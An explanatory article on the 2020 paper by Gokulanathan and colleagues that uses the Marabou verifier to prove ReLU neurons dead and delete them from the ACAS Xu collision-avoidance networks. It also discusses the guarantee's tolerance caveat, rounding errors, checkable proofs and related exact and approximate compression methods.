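# "Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification" (Gokulanathan, Feldsher, Malca, Barrett and Katz, 2020)

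## What problem does the paper address, and what can a verifier prove?

*Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, a paper from the 2020 NASA Formal Methods Symposium, presents a way to shrink a trained neural network without changing what it computes. The method uses a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network for every input at once, to find neurons that always output zero, and then deletes them. The first version of the paper, *Simplifying Neural Networks with the Marabou Verification Engine* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019), reports a test on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The method removed 4% of the neurons on average, and at most 29 of 300 (about 10%) from a single network.

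That first version, an October 2019 preprint, had the name of the verifier, Marabou, in its title. The 2020 version dropped Marabou from the title and presented NNSimplify, a proof-of-concept tool that can work with any verifier, a possibility already mentioned in the preprint. Clark Barrett worked at Stanford, and the other four authors, including Guy Katz, worked at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Barrett and Katz also belong to the group that built Marabou.

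### Networks and the usual way to shrink them

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the inputs and the outputs) multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total (the pre-activation). The networks in the paper use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer computes weighted sums without a ReLU.

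Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give an example network small enough to work by hand. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases. Neuron A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), neuron B computes ReLU(2x₂ + x₃), and the network outputs B − A. For the input (0, 1, 1), A's pre-activation is 0 − 1 = −1, so A outputs 0. B's pre-activation is 2 + 1 = 3, so B outputs 3 and the network returns 3 − 0 = 3.

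Neural networks can have millions of neurons, and large ones take up more space, use more energy and respond more slowly. Engineers therefore prune them. They usually delete connections with very small weights, assuming that these hardly affect the output, and remove any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. Then they retrain the smaller network to recover lost accuracy. Gokulanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned network can perform about as well as the original.

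But pruning doesn't guarantee anything about untested inputs. A small weight can still matter if the value it multiplies is large, and retraining then shifts the other weights too. The engineer ends up with a different function and checks it only on a finite set of inputs. That may be fine for a photo-sorting app, but it isn't enough for collision avoidance. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't prove that a network with continuous inputs always behaves correctly.

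Choosing which neurons to remove by the size of their weights also misses some that could be removed safely. Suppose a neuron subtracts one value from another, with weights of 1 and −1, and the two values are always equal. The neuron always outputs zero, but its weights are as large as any others in the network, so a rule that removes only neurons with small weights would keep it. Finding it requires reasoning about how the network behaves on all inputs.

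### What a verifier does with a question

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the network's values. The question is whether any input in the region makes the condition true. Marabou can return three results, which Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, label as follows:

- SAT (satisfiable): such an input exists, and the verifier supplies one.
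- UNSAT (unsatisfiable): no such input exists.
- TIMEOUT: the time limit passed without an answer.

The condition usually describes unwanted behavior, so an UNSAT answer proves that this behavior never occurs in the region. A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network on the input the verifier supplies. If the verifier times out, we still don't know whether the behavior can occur.

Suppose we want to know whether the small network with neurons A and B can ever output −2 or lower when each input is between 0 and 1. Testing a thousand inputs would find no such case, but it would not prove that none exists.

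Marabou starts by giving each neuron two variables, one for its pre-activation and one for its output. Apart from the ReLUs, everything is then linear: equations for the weighted sums, and upper and lower bounds on the variables. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find values that satisfy such constraints or show that there are none. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, sets out the basic loop:

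1. Marabou looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, without insisting that the ReLUs hold.
2. If there are none, the answer is UNSAT.
3. If it finds some, and they happen to respect every ReLU as well, the answer is SAT.
4. Otherwise it splits the query in two on one of the ReLUs. In the active case the pre-activation is at least zero and the output equals it. In the inactive case the pre-activation is at most zero and the output is zero. Either way that ReLU has become linear, and the loop starts again on each half.

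The original query is UNSAT only if every branch ends in a contradiction.

In the example, only A needs to be split into cases. B's pre-activation, 2x₂ + x₃, cannot be negative when the inputs are between 0 and 1, so B is stably active, meaning it behaves as a linear function over the whole region. If A is inactive, the network's output is 2x₂ + x₃, which is at least 0. If A is active, the output is 2x₂ + x₃ − (x₁ − x₂), or 3x₂ + x₃ − x₁, which is at least −1. The output stays above −2 in both cases, so two short calculations establish UNSAT for infinitely many inputs.

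### Why the size of the network matters so much

Each undecided ReLU has two cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check. In practice the number is far smaller, because bounds like the one on B settle some ReLUs in advance and each split tends to settle others. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, on networks with 300 ReLUs each, and often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest. Even so, proving one safety property on 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing, and the attempts on four more timed out.

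A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues argued in the same paper that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into a question about a network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. They also showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

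NP-completeness means roughly that a SAT answer is quick to confirm once somebody supplies the right choice of active or inactive for every ReLU, because the check is then a single linear program. Nobody knows a method that finds the right choice, or rules one out, without taking exponential time in the worst cases. An UNSAT answer, the kind that would justify deleting a neuron, proves that a property holds for every input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that proving this is coNP-complete, and for problems of that class nobody knows of a short certificate that always exists.

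Gokulanathan and colleagues say that verification becomes exponentially harder as networks grow. This is true in the worst case, though many individual queries are much easier. The difficulty depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the number of weights. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The size of the input region also matters. In a small enough region around a single input, every ReLU may stay on one side of zero, which leaves the verifier no cases to split. A query about whether a neuron ever produces a positive value has to cover the whole input domain, so it benefits much less from this.

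### How far to trust an UNSAT answer, and Marabou today

A verifier is sound if its UNSAT answers are always correct. Marabou's procedure is sound in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Isac and colleagues warn that these errors can compromise soundness and that even leading verifiers occasionally return wrong results.

One remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. Marabou has gained this option since the 2020 paper. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report certificates for 113 of 180 UNSAT-checking benchmarks on the collision-avoidance networks. PICID, which builds on Marabou, goes further by producing proofs in a standard format, and more than 99% of them passed an independent check. PICID returned one unsound result in its tests, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that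 might have caused it.

Marabou at first handled two kinds of non-linear constraint, ReLU and maximum, but version 2.0 handles more than ten. A newer search procedure has replaced Reluplex as the default, and version 2.0 ran at least ten times faster than an early version on 263 of 745 test queries. Isac's July 2026 tutorial presents Marabou as a mature verifier that lets users choose the rule for picking the next split and can divide one query among parallel workers. Marabou took second place in the field's annual competition in 2023, but it is not among the 13 tools that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

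### Equivalent networks and dead neurons

Two networks are equivalent on a domain if they give identical outputs for every input in it. Equivalence is a much stronger condition than equal accuracy, since two networks can both score 98% on a test and still disagree on many inputs.

A dead neuron is a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input in the domain. It contributes a weight times zero to each neuron in the next layer, so deleting it and its connections doesn't change any later value. The smaller network is equivalent to the original on that domain and needs no retraining. To prove that a neuron is dead, a verifier checks whether any input in the domain gives it an output above zero. The neuron is dead if the verifier returns UNSAT, meaning that no such input exists.

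Whether a neuron is dead depends on the input domain. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2). For x between 0 and 1, the pre-activation lies between −2 and −1, so the neuron is dead, but at x = 3 it outputs 1. Deleting it leaves the network's output unchanged for x between 0 and 1 but may change it at x = 3. An UNSAT answer also holds for any smaller region inside the one the verifier examined, as Elsaleh and colleagues prove in a more general form, but not necessarily for a larger one. A wider domain makes the guarantee more useful but leaves fewer neurons dead.

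### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises either that the aircraft is clear of conflict or that it should turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). One design stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, and Katz and colleagues mention concern about fitting the table into the memory of certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks that can replace the table and together need less than 3 megabytes.

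Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, for a total of 300 neurons per network and 13,500 across all 45.

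A smaller network helps on a drone, where memory is scarce, but most of the saving came from the step from gigabytes to megabytes, and removing another 4% of the neurons adds little. The ACAS Xu networks are a good test case mainly because they are small enough for a verifier to handle and because an unnoticed change in their advice could cause a collision. Verification researchers still use them. Ladner and colleagues count 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition.

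Although the networks are small, checking them neuron by neuron would be slow. Running one query for each of the 13,500 hidden neurons, with a limit of four hours per query, could take a single machine up to about six years.

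## How does the tool find removable neurons, and how exact is the result?

NNSimplify avoids most of those queries by first running each network on random inputs. A neuron that gives a positive output even once cannot be dead, so the tool sends the verifier only the neurons that output zero for every random input.

### A dead neuron with ordinary weights

*Simplifying Neural Networks Using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan et al., 2020) gives the full network behind the earlier example of a neuron that subtracts two equal values. The input v₁ feeds two neurons, v₂ and v₃, with a weight of 1 each. The next neuron computes v₄ = v₂ − v₃, and the output v₅ copies v₄. If the input is 7, v₂ and v₃ are both 7 and v₄ is 0.

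The query for a non-zero v₄ returns UNSAT, so the tool can delete v₄. It can then delete v₂ and v₃, which no longer feed into anything. The remaining network always outputs zero, as the original did.

Marabou can determine that v₂ and v₃ cancel because it keeps the equations that link both neurons to v₁. An analysis that tracked only each neuron's range would miss this. If v₁ lies between 0 and 1, so do v₂ and v₃, and from those two ranges alone v₄ could be anything from −1 to 1.

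### The three steps

1. The tool runs the network on random inputs and crosses off every hidden neuron that outputs anything other than zero. The neurons left over are the candidates.
2. For each candidate, the tool builds a smaller network that ends at that neuron, and the verifier checks whether the neuron's output can differ from zero. If the answer is UNSAT, the tool marks the neuron for removal. After a SAT answer or a timeout, the neuron stays.
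3. The tool deletes the marked neurons and their connections, along with any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections as a result.

Cutting the network off in step 2 is safe because later layers cannot affect an earlier neuron's value, and it makes the queries easier. In an ACAS Xu network, a candidate in the second hidden layer depends on only 50 other ReLUs, and a candidate in the sixth depends on 250. A first-layer candidate depends on none because its pre-activation is a weighted sum of the five inputs, so simple arithmetic gives its maximum. The queries are independent, so they can run on separate machines.

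In step 3, a neuron that has lost all its incoming connections still outputs its bias if the bias is positive. Deleting that neuron preserves the network's function only if the tool multiplies the bias by each outgoing weight and adds the result to the bias of the connected neuron in the next layer.

The verifier checks each candidate in the original network, but the tool deletes all the proven ones at once. This is safe for neurons that are exactly dead. Deleting the dead neurons in the first layer that contains any changes no value in the next layer, just as with a single dead neuron. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. Since no value changes, deleting one dead neuron cannot make another one fire, and every proof about the original network stays valid.

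### What the experiment found

Gokulanathan and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with uniformly random inputs on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. This left 1,069 candidates for removal among the 13,500 hidden neurons, or about 24 per network. With a four-hour limit per query, narrowing the candidates cut the worst-case computing time on a single machine from about six years to six months.

Marabou returned UNSAT for 535 candidates and SAT for 15, and the other 519 queries timed out. Deleting those 535 neurons produced the 4% average reduction mentioned earlier. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 neurons, and the maximum was 29. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, reran the method on all 45 networks and also got a 4% reduction.

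Simulations and SAT answers showed that 12,446 of the neurons can fire, so at most 1,054 (the 535 plus the 519) can be dead. Even a verifier that never timed out could remove at most 7.8% of the neurons this way.

Although there are only 15 SAT answers, they justify the verification step. Each of these neurons stayed at zero for 20,000 random inputs, but Marabou found an input on which it fires. A tool that relied on simulation alone would have deleted all 15, along with the 519 undecided neurons. Random sampling is bound to miss some neurons that fire only on rare inputs, which could be the dangerous ones in a collision-avoidance system. For example, a neuron that fires on 1 input in 20,000 has a 37% chance of staying at zero through 20,000 random tries.

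The 2019 preprint also reports a search for pairs of neurons that always output the same value. Such a pair can be merged without changing the network's output, by deleting one neuron and adding its outgoing weights to those of the other. Gokulanathan and colleagues again used simulation followed by verification, treating values within 0.01 of each other as equal, and found no pairs to merge in these networks. They suggested trying larger tolerances and using a verifier to bound the resulting change in the output. The 2020 version mentions merging only as a possible extension and does not report the search or its negative result.

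### Is the smaller network really equivalent?

The 2020 paper describes the simplified network as "completely equivalent to the original". The queries in the experiment prove slightly less than that.

A query for a dead neuron should check whether its output v can differ from zero, which for a ReLU means v > 0. Marabou, like many tools based on linear programming, cannot express this strict inequality directly and accepts only conditions such as v ≥ ε, for some chosen number ε. Every ReLU output satisfies v ≥ 0, so ε must be positive, and Gokulanathan and colleagues used 0.01. An UNSAT answer proves only that v stays below 0.01, so the tool would also delete a neuron whose largest output is 0.005.

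The annual verification competition has had a similar problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small margin, which Ladner and colleagues point out can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample no longer overrules another tool's UNSAT answer. In NNSimplify, the tolerance can cause the opposite error. Raising the threshold from just above zero to 0.01 can turn a SAT query into an UNSAT one, and the tool then deletes a live neuron.

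One such deletion has a small effect. If the neuron's outgoing weight is 3, the next neuron's pre-activation shifts by less than 0.03. But errors can add up. If all 50 neurons in a layer are off by 0.03 and feed the next layer with weights of 1, a neuron there could be off by 1.5, and the error can grow again in every later layer. Lahav and Katz show how to compute the worst-case error layer by layer. For a broader set of removals, they obtained an error bound on the outputs of 0.02 with a tolerance of 0.0001, and 525 with a tolerance of 0.01. They call these bounds far from tight, so the real errors are probably much smaller. Gokulanathan and colleagues give no bound for their own deletions.

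They give a reason to think that the tolerance, ε, hardly matters. When they varied it from 0.00001 to 0.1 on one network, the tool removed almost the same neurons each time, and they attribute the small differences to timeouts. They conclude that neurons tend either to be obsolete or to take on large values. This is good evidence that few neurons on that network peak between 0.00001 and 0.1. But the published plot covers only one of the 45 networks, and checking outputs against a positive ε, however small, can't prove that they are exactly zero.

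In a later paper, Wu and colleagues, including Barrett and Katz, more cautiously describe this kind of pruning as preserving the output "up to a given error margin". However, the same sentence also covers Lahav and Katz's method, which deliberately allows small errors.

The gap is easy to close by putting the condition on the pre-activation z, where v = max(0, z). Marabou has a separate variable for z and accepts the condition z ≥ 0. If the answer is UNSAT, z is negative on every input in the domain, so v is exactly zero and the neuron is dead.

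This stricter query misses some dead neurons. In the toy network, the pre-activation of v₄ is v₂ − v₃ = 0 on every input, so z ≥ 0 is SAT even though v₄ always outputs 0. Such exact zeros should be rare in trained networks, and missing one only leaves a removable neuron in place. The threshold could also be set slightly below zero to allow for rounding errors.

| Query | What UNSAT proves | Answer for v₄ |
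|---|---|---|
| v ≥ 0.01 (the 2020 experiment) | The output stays below 0.01 | UNSAT |
| z ≥ 0 | The output is exactly zero | SAT |
| z ≥ −0.01 | The output is exactly zero, with a margin of 0.01 | SAT |

Rerunning the 535 successful queries with z ≥ 0 would show how many of the deleted neurons are provably dead. If Gokulanathan and colleagues are right that neurons are either obsolete or large, nearly all should pass.

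### Which inputs does the proof cover?

Neither version of the paper states which input domain the queries covered, but it was presumably the normal operating range of each input. The phrase "every possible input" in the 2020 text can't mean all real numbers, because a first-layer neuron with any non-zero weight fires if the matching input is extreme enough, and uniform sampling is impossible over an unbounded range. Confirming the domain requires checking the code, which Gokulanathan and colleagues shared through a Google Drive link.

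The share of neurons that are dead or stably active depends heavily on the input domain. Lahav and Katz found that it was 4.2% over the whole domain. When they cut the domain into 32,768 small boxes, the average share within a box was at least 67%. An engineer who installs a simplified network therefore needs to know the domain and make sure that no input falls outside it, for instance after a sensor fault.

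### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Rounding errors in the verifier could also lead the tool to delete a live neuron. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, and three tools lost points for this on the ACAS Xu networks. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that attackers could exploit such errors, and says that proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible because the software is too complex.

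Isac, Barrett and colleagues developed the checkable proofs that Marabou can now produce (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). Each proof is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a query into cases, and each branch ends in a short calculation that rules out that case.

In the example, x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1. One branch assumes two neurons are both active. The second neuron's pre-activation is then −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2, but an active neuron's pre-activation must be at least 0. The proof stores the multipliers that combine the network's equations into this contradiction, so the checker only has to redo the sum.

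On ACAS Xu safety queries, the proofs had 1.46 million such end points, and more than 99.99% of them were correct. A slower, trusted solver confirmed the rest, so all 113 of Marabou's UNSAT answers were right. This is reassuring about the earlier experiment's 535 UNSAT answers, which came from an older version of Marabou and have no certificates. But the evidence is indirect, because the safety queries concern the networks' outputs rather than their hidden neurons.

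Checkable proofs have limits too. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proofs in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* also leave out the simplification that Marabou applies to each query before it starts recording. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. One answer is the formally verified checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), which accepted all 90 proofs in a test on a robot-navigation network.

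The installed network also rounds its numbers, so a neuron whose maximum pre-activation is just below zero in exact arithmetic might be slightly positive on real hardware. The query z ≥ −0.01 would help, because an UNSAT answer shows that z stays below −0.01, a margin much larger than ordinary rounding errors in a network of this size.

### Could current verifiers settle the 519 timeouts?

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2020. In the 2026 competition, three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original attempts at these queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline tool, solved about half of the queries.

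The competition queries are easier than the 519 in one respect, because they cover only part of the input space. A query about a dead neuron has to cover all of it, although it involves a smaller network. The closest comparison in the competition is cersyve, a set of 12 queries about control systems with two to six inputs, which cover every state within fixed bounds. Three tools settled all 12, but the cersyve networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

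A current verifier could therefore probably settle many of the 519 queries. PyRAT would be a natural choice, since its developers say it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt. Lahav and Katz repeated the experiment in 2021 but do not report how many queries timed out. If all 519 neurons proved to be dead, the average number removed per network would rise from about 12 to about 23.

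## What else can be removed from a network with a guarantee?

Deleting dead neurons can shrink the ACAS Xu networks by at most 7.8%. To shrink networks further, researchers have looked for other kinds of neurons to remove, changed how they train the network, narrowed the input domain or accepted a weaker guarantee.

### An earlier method that also merges neurons

Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam described deleting provably dead neurons in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* in May 2019, five months before Gokulanathan and colleagues posted their first preprint. Kumar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that used such neurons to compress a network.

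The two groups seem to have worked independently. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* does not cite Kumar and colleagues, and neither do Lahav and Katz a year later. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2020 follow-up by Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, does not cite the Marabou work. Gokulanathan and colleagues add a workflow that filters candidates by simulation and can use any verifier, along with a test on networks designed for a safety-critical task.

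Kumar and colleagues find removable neurons with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. The solver searches for the largest and smallest pre-activation the neuron can reach on the input domain. The neuron is dead if the largest is zero or less, and stably active if the smallest is zero or more. This test uses the pre-activation, so it needs no tolerance like the 0.01 in NNSimplify.

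A stably active neuron can't simply be deleted, because its output varies with the input. But it is a linear function on the whole domain, so other neurons in its layer may already carry the same information. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and that a layer contains three neurons:

- P = x₁ + x₂ + 1
- Q = x₁ − x₂ + 2
- R = 2x₁ + 5

All three are always positive, and R = P + Q + 2. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies R by 3, the algorithm can delete R, add 3 to that neuron's weights for P and for Q, and add 6 to its bias. The neuron receives the same total as before.

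In general, the algorithm can merge a stably active neuron R into other stably active neurons in its layer if R's weights are a linear combination of theirs. If w_R = Σ αₖwₖ, where k ranges over those other neurons, then R's output is Σ αₖhₖ + (b_R − Σ αₖbₖ), where h is a neuron's output and b is its bias. Gokulanathan and colleagues list a similar step, removing neurons that are linear combinations of others, as future work.

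Merging requires many stably active neurons with few weights each. Every neuron in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has five weights, so if six of them were stably active, the weights of at least one would be a linear combination of the others' weights, making that neuron redundant. In a network that takes images as input, a first-layer neuron can have hundreds of weights, so such a combination is much less likely.

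### Dead neurons depend on how the network was trained

Serra and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers. Some were trained with ℓ1 regularization, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. With 100 neurons per layer, the averages over 31 networks for each setting were:

| ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed |
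|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 14.9% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 30.8% |

Without the penalty, the method found nothing to remove at this width or at the two smaller ones. A mild penalty made about 15% of the neurons removable and slightly improved accuracy. Five times that penalty doubled the share of removable neurons but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Serra and colleagues explain that the penalty makes a neuron's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias. If the bias is negative, no input can raise the pre-activation above zero. Without the penalty, the large input domain makes it harder to find neurons that never fire. Each of the 784 pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, so some image, however meaningless, nearly always makes a given neuron fire.

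All the neurons removed in this test were dead, and merging removed none. With the mild penalty, the networks had on average 11 stably active neurons in the first layer and 18 in the second. Each of these neurons has many more weights than that, so none was a linear combination of the others.

In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), Serra, Kumar and colleagues replaced their separate optimizations for each neuron with a single MILP. The median speedup was 83 times on MNIST and 183 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. This let them test networks with two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100. The method again found almost nothing to remove from networks trained without ℓ1 regularization, but with it, the method removed around 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST networks that were as accurate as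 unregularized ones.

A tool that relies on dead neurons may therefore find none in a network trained in the usual way. The 4% found in the ACAS Xu networks depends on how those 45 networks were trained, so it is a poor guide to other networks. Kumar and colleagues found that over 40% of neurons were dead in MNIST networks trained with both an ℓ1 penalty and adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes). An engineer who wants to remove neurons exactly should plan for it before training.

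The 2021 experiments support one argument in the Marabou paper, that pruning by weight size misses connections that are safe to remove. When Serra and colleagues pruned the same share of connections by weight size, they left in place 18% of the connections that the exact method had removed.

### Four kinds of redundancy

Lahav and Katz built directly on the 2020 paper. Their tool looks for ReLUs that it can replace with a linear function, and they define four kinds:

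- A phase-redundant neuron is either dead or stably active. Replacing it with a linear function changes nothing.
- A forward-redundant neuron affects some later layers, but its effects cancel out before they reach the output.
- A relaxed-redundant neuron is close enough to a linear function that replacing it causes only a small error, below a limit the user chooses.
- A result-preserving redundant neuron can affect the output scores but never changes which label wins.

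Once a neuron is linear, the tool can remove it by connecting its inputs directly to the neurons it feeds. This works even for a single stably active neuron, because it doesn't have to be merged with others. However, the new connections skip a layer and can outnumber the ones removed. A neuron in a middle layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 incoming and 50 outgoing connections, so removing it eliminates 100 weights, but linking the two neighboring layers directly can add 2,500. Further removals from the same layer reuse those links, so the network shrinks only after more than 25 removals. Lahav and Katz report the number of neurons removed, which is a poor measure of memory saved when the removals are few and scattered.

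To prove that a neuron's effects cancel out, the tool gives the verifier two copies of the later layers, one with the neuron's real output as input and one with the linear replacement. If the verifier proves that the two final outputs never differ, the replacement is exact. This query is much larger than a query about a dead neuron, which can leave out the later layers.

#### How large is the error from a linear replacement?

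Suppose a neuron's pre-activation x always lies between a negative lower bound lb and a positive upper bound ub. ReLU(x) is then 0 at lb and ub at the other end. A straight line between these two points lies above the ReLU, and the gap is widest at x = 0. Lowering the line by half that gap gives the best linear replacement:

ℓ(x) = ub·x / (ub − lb) − lb·ub / (2(ub − lb))

Its largest error is −lb·ub / (2(ub − lb)), which it reaches at lb, 0 and ub.

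If lb = −0.1 and ub = 10, the error is at most 1 / 20.2, or about 0.05. Using x as the replacement would give an error of up to 0.1, and using zero would give an error of up to 10. The neuron is almost stably active, so removing it loses little precision. If lb were −10 instead, even the best line would have an error of up to 2.5.

This is the error at one neuron, and later weights can magnify it. Lahav and Katz point out that the line with the smallest error at the neuron does not necessarily have the smallest effect on the network's output.

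#### Why label-preserving removals need a joint check

Lahav and Katz give an example in which a network scores an input 1.3 for label 1 and 0.3 for label 2. Replacing one neuron with zero changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.6. Label 1 still has the higher score, but the margin falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

A second neuron might also be removable on its own, with its removal cutting the lead by 0.6. Removing both neurons would turn a lead of 1.0 into a deficit of 0.2 and change the label. Dead neurons don't have this problem, because deleting one doesn't change any value that another depends on.

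The tool therefore first checks each neuron separately and then uses simulation to assemble a set that appears safe to remove together. Finally, it checks the whole set with a single verifier query. In the experiment described below, this last check succeeded in 75% of cases.

### Cutting up the input domain

On the full input domain, the extra kinds of redundancy hardly helped. Removing stably active neurons as well as dead ones raised the share removed from 4% to only 4.2%. Allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised this to 4.6%, with a bound of 2.64 on the change in the outputs. An error of 0.01 raised it to 4.9%, but the bound was then 525, which, as mentioned earlier, is too loose to be of practical use.

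They got much better results when they simplified a separate copy of the network for each of the 32,768 small parts mentioned earlier. They had divided the domain into these parts by halving the range of each of the five inputs three times.

In a random sample of 50 parts, the tool removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. Phase-redundant neurons accounted for 70.2 percentage points of this, so their removal was exact. Removing the neurons that made up the other 12.3 points preserved only the label. In some parts the tool removed every neuron and left a purely linear function, while in one it removed only 58%.

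MILP, with a limit of 10 seconds per query, found 68.5 of the 70.2 points without a full verifier. Marabou, with four hours per query, added the remaining 1.7.

The drawback is the amount of storage required. Even if every part became purely linear, each would still need 25 weights and 5 biases, for a total of about 983,000 numbers, 74 times as many as in the original network. With 82.5% of the neurons removed, a typical part would need roughly 1,700 weights, assuming the remaining neurons are spread evenly over the layers. At four bytes per weight, all 45 networks would then take up about 10 gigabytes, compared with just over 2 gigabytes for the lookup table they were meant to replace.

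Evaluating one part would take about an eighth as many multiplications as evaluating the original network, so the method could suit a device that has plenty of storage but must respond quickly, and Lahav and Katz recommend it for such cases. It suits a drone with limited memory poorly. It also scales badly with the number of inputs, since halving each of MNIST's 784 pixel ranges once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

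### Checking a network after ordinary compression

Another approach is to compress the network by any method and then verify the result. This allows much larger reductions, because the compression doesn't have to be provably safe. The guarantee then depends on what the verifier checks.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) checks whether a compressed network still satisfies a specific property that the original satisfied. The answer is exact, but it covers only that property and does not show that the two networks are equivalent.

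Their tool saves time by reusing the proof from the original network. When the solver rules out a combination of active and inactive neurons, the tool looks for the smallest contradictory part of that combination, called a minimal unsat core. It then tests whether the same contradictions hold in the compressed network, and searches further only where they don't.

Li and Li tried this on ACAS Xu networks after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. In 94% of the cases, at least 95% of the contradictions still held, and verification was on average 14.1 times faster than with their plain solver. They also removed 20% of the connections from eight MNIST networks, the largest with two layers of 100 neurons. Fewer contradictions still held in these networks, and the average speed-up fell to 9.2 times. In three cases the tool was much slower than the plain solver. The comparison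 also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the plain solver was a basic one that they built themselves, and they concede that overall performance may be unsatisfactory.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares the outputs of the two networks directly, but its guarantee is probabilistic. Under this guarantee, the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a given share of the inputs in a region, for example 99.99%. The tool tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, treating a pruned neuron as one that always outputs zero. It then bounds the final difference from below and above with two linear functions of the input, and uses their variance to estimate how often the difference could exceed ε.

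This works on much larger networks. Li and colleagues pruned up to 15% of a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, over 30 times as many neurons in total as an ACAS Xu network. But the guarantee covered only changes to 30 randomly chosen pixels in a given image, while NNSimplify's queries cover a whole input domain.

The probabilistic guarantee excludes 0.01% of inputs and covered pixel changes 9% to 20% larger than a worst-case guarantee did, a modest gain for giving up certainty. It does not limit how much the networks may differ on the excluded inputs. It also assumes that the inputs vary independently, which is not true of the distance, angle and speeds of two approaching aircraft.

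### Reusing work between similar queries

Simplifying a network takes many queries about the same neurons, and most verifiers start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues changed Marabou to record every combination of active and inactive ReLUs it has ruled out and skip those combinations in later queries. The answers remain as exact as before, provided the network stays the same and the new query's input region and output condition are at least as strict as the old ones.

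Splitting a single hard query meets this requirement. If a query times out, Marabou can halve the input region and carry over everything it has already ruled out. Queries about two different dead-neuron candidates don't meet the requirement, because each has its own output condition.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking system with four input dimensions. Reusing earlier results cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and let Marabou solve all 491 queries instead of 489. On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, the speed-up was 1.35 times.

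They did not try the technique on network simplification, but the 519 queries that timed out in the 2020 experiment would be natural candidates. The networks have only five inputs, so splitting the domain is practical, and a neuron that is dead in every part is dead over the whole domain. Splitting would probably help more than reuse, since a twofold speedup from reuse would matter only for queries that were close to finishing when they timed out.

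## How does removing neurons differ from repairing a network?

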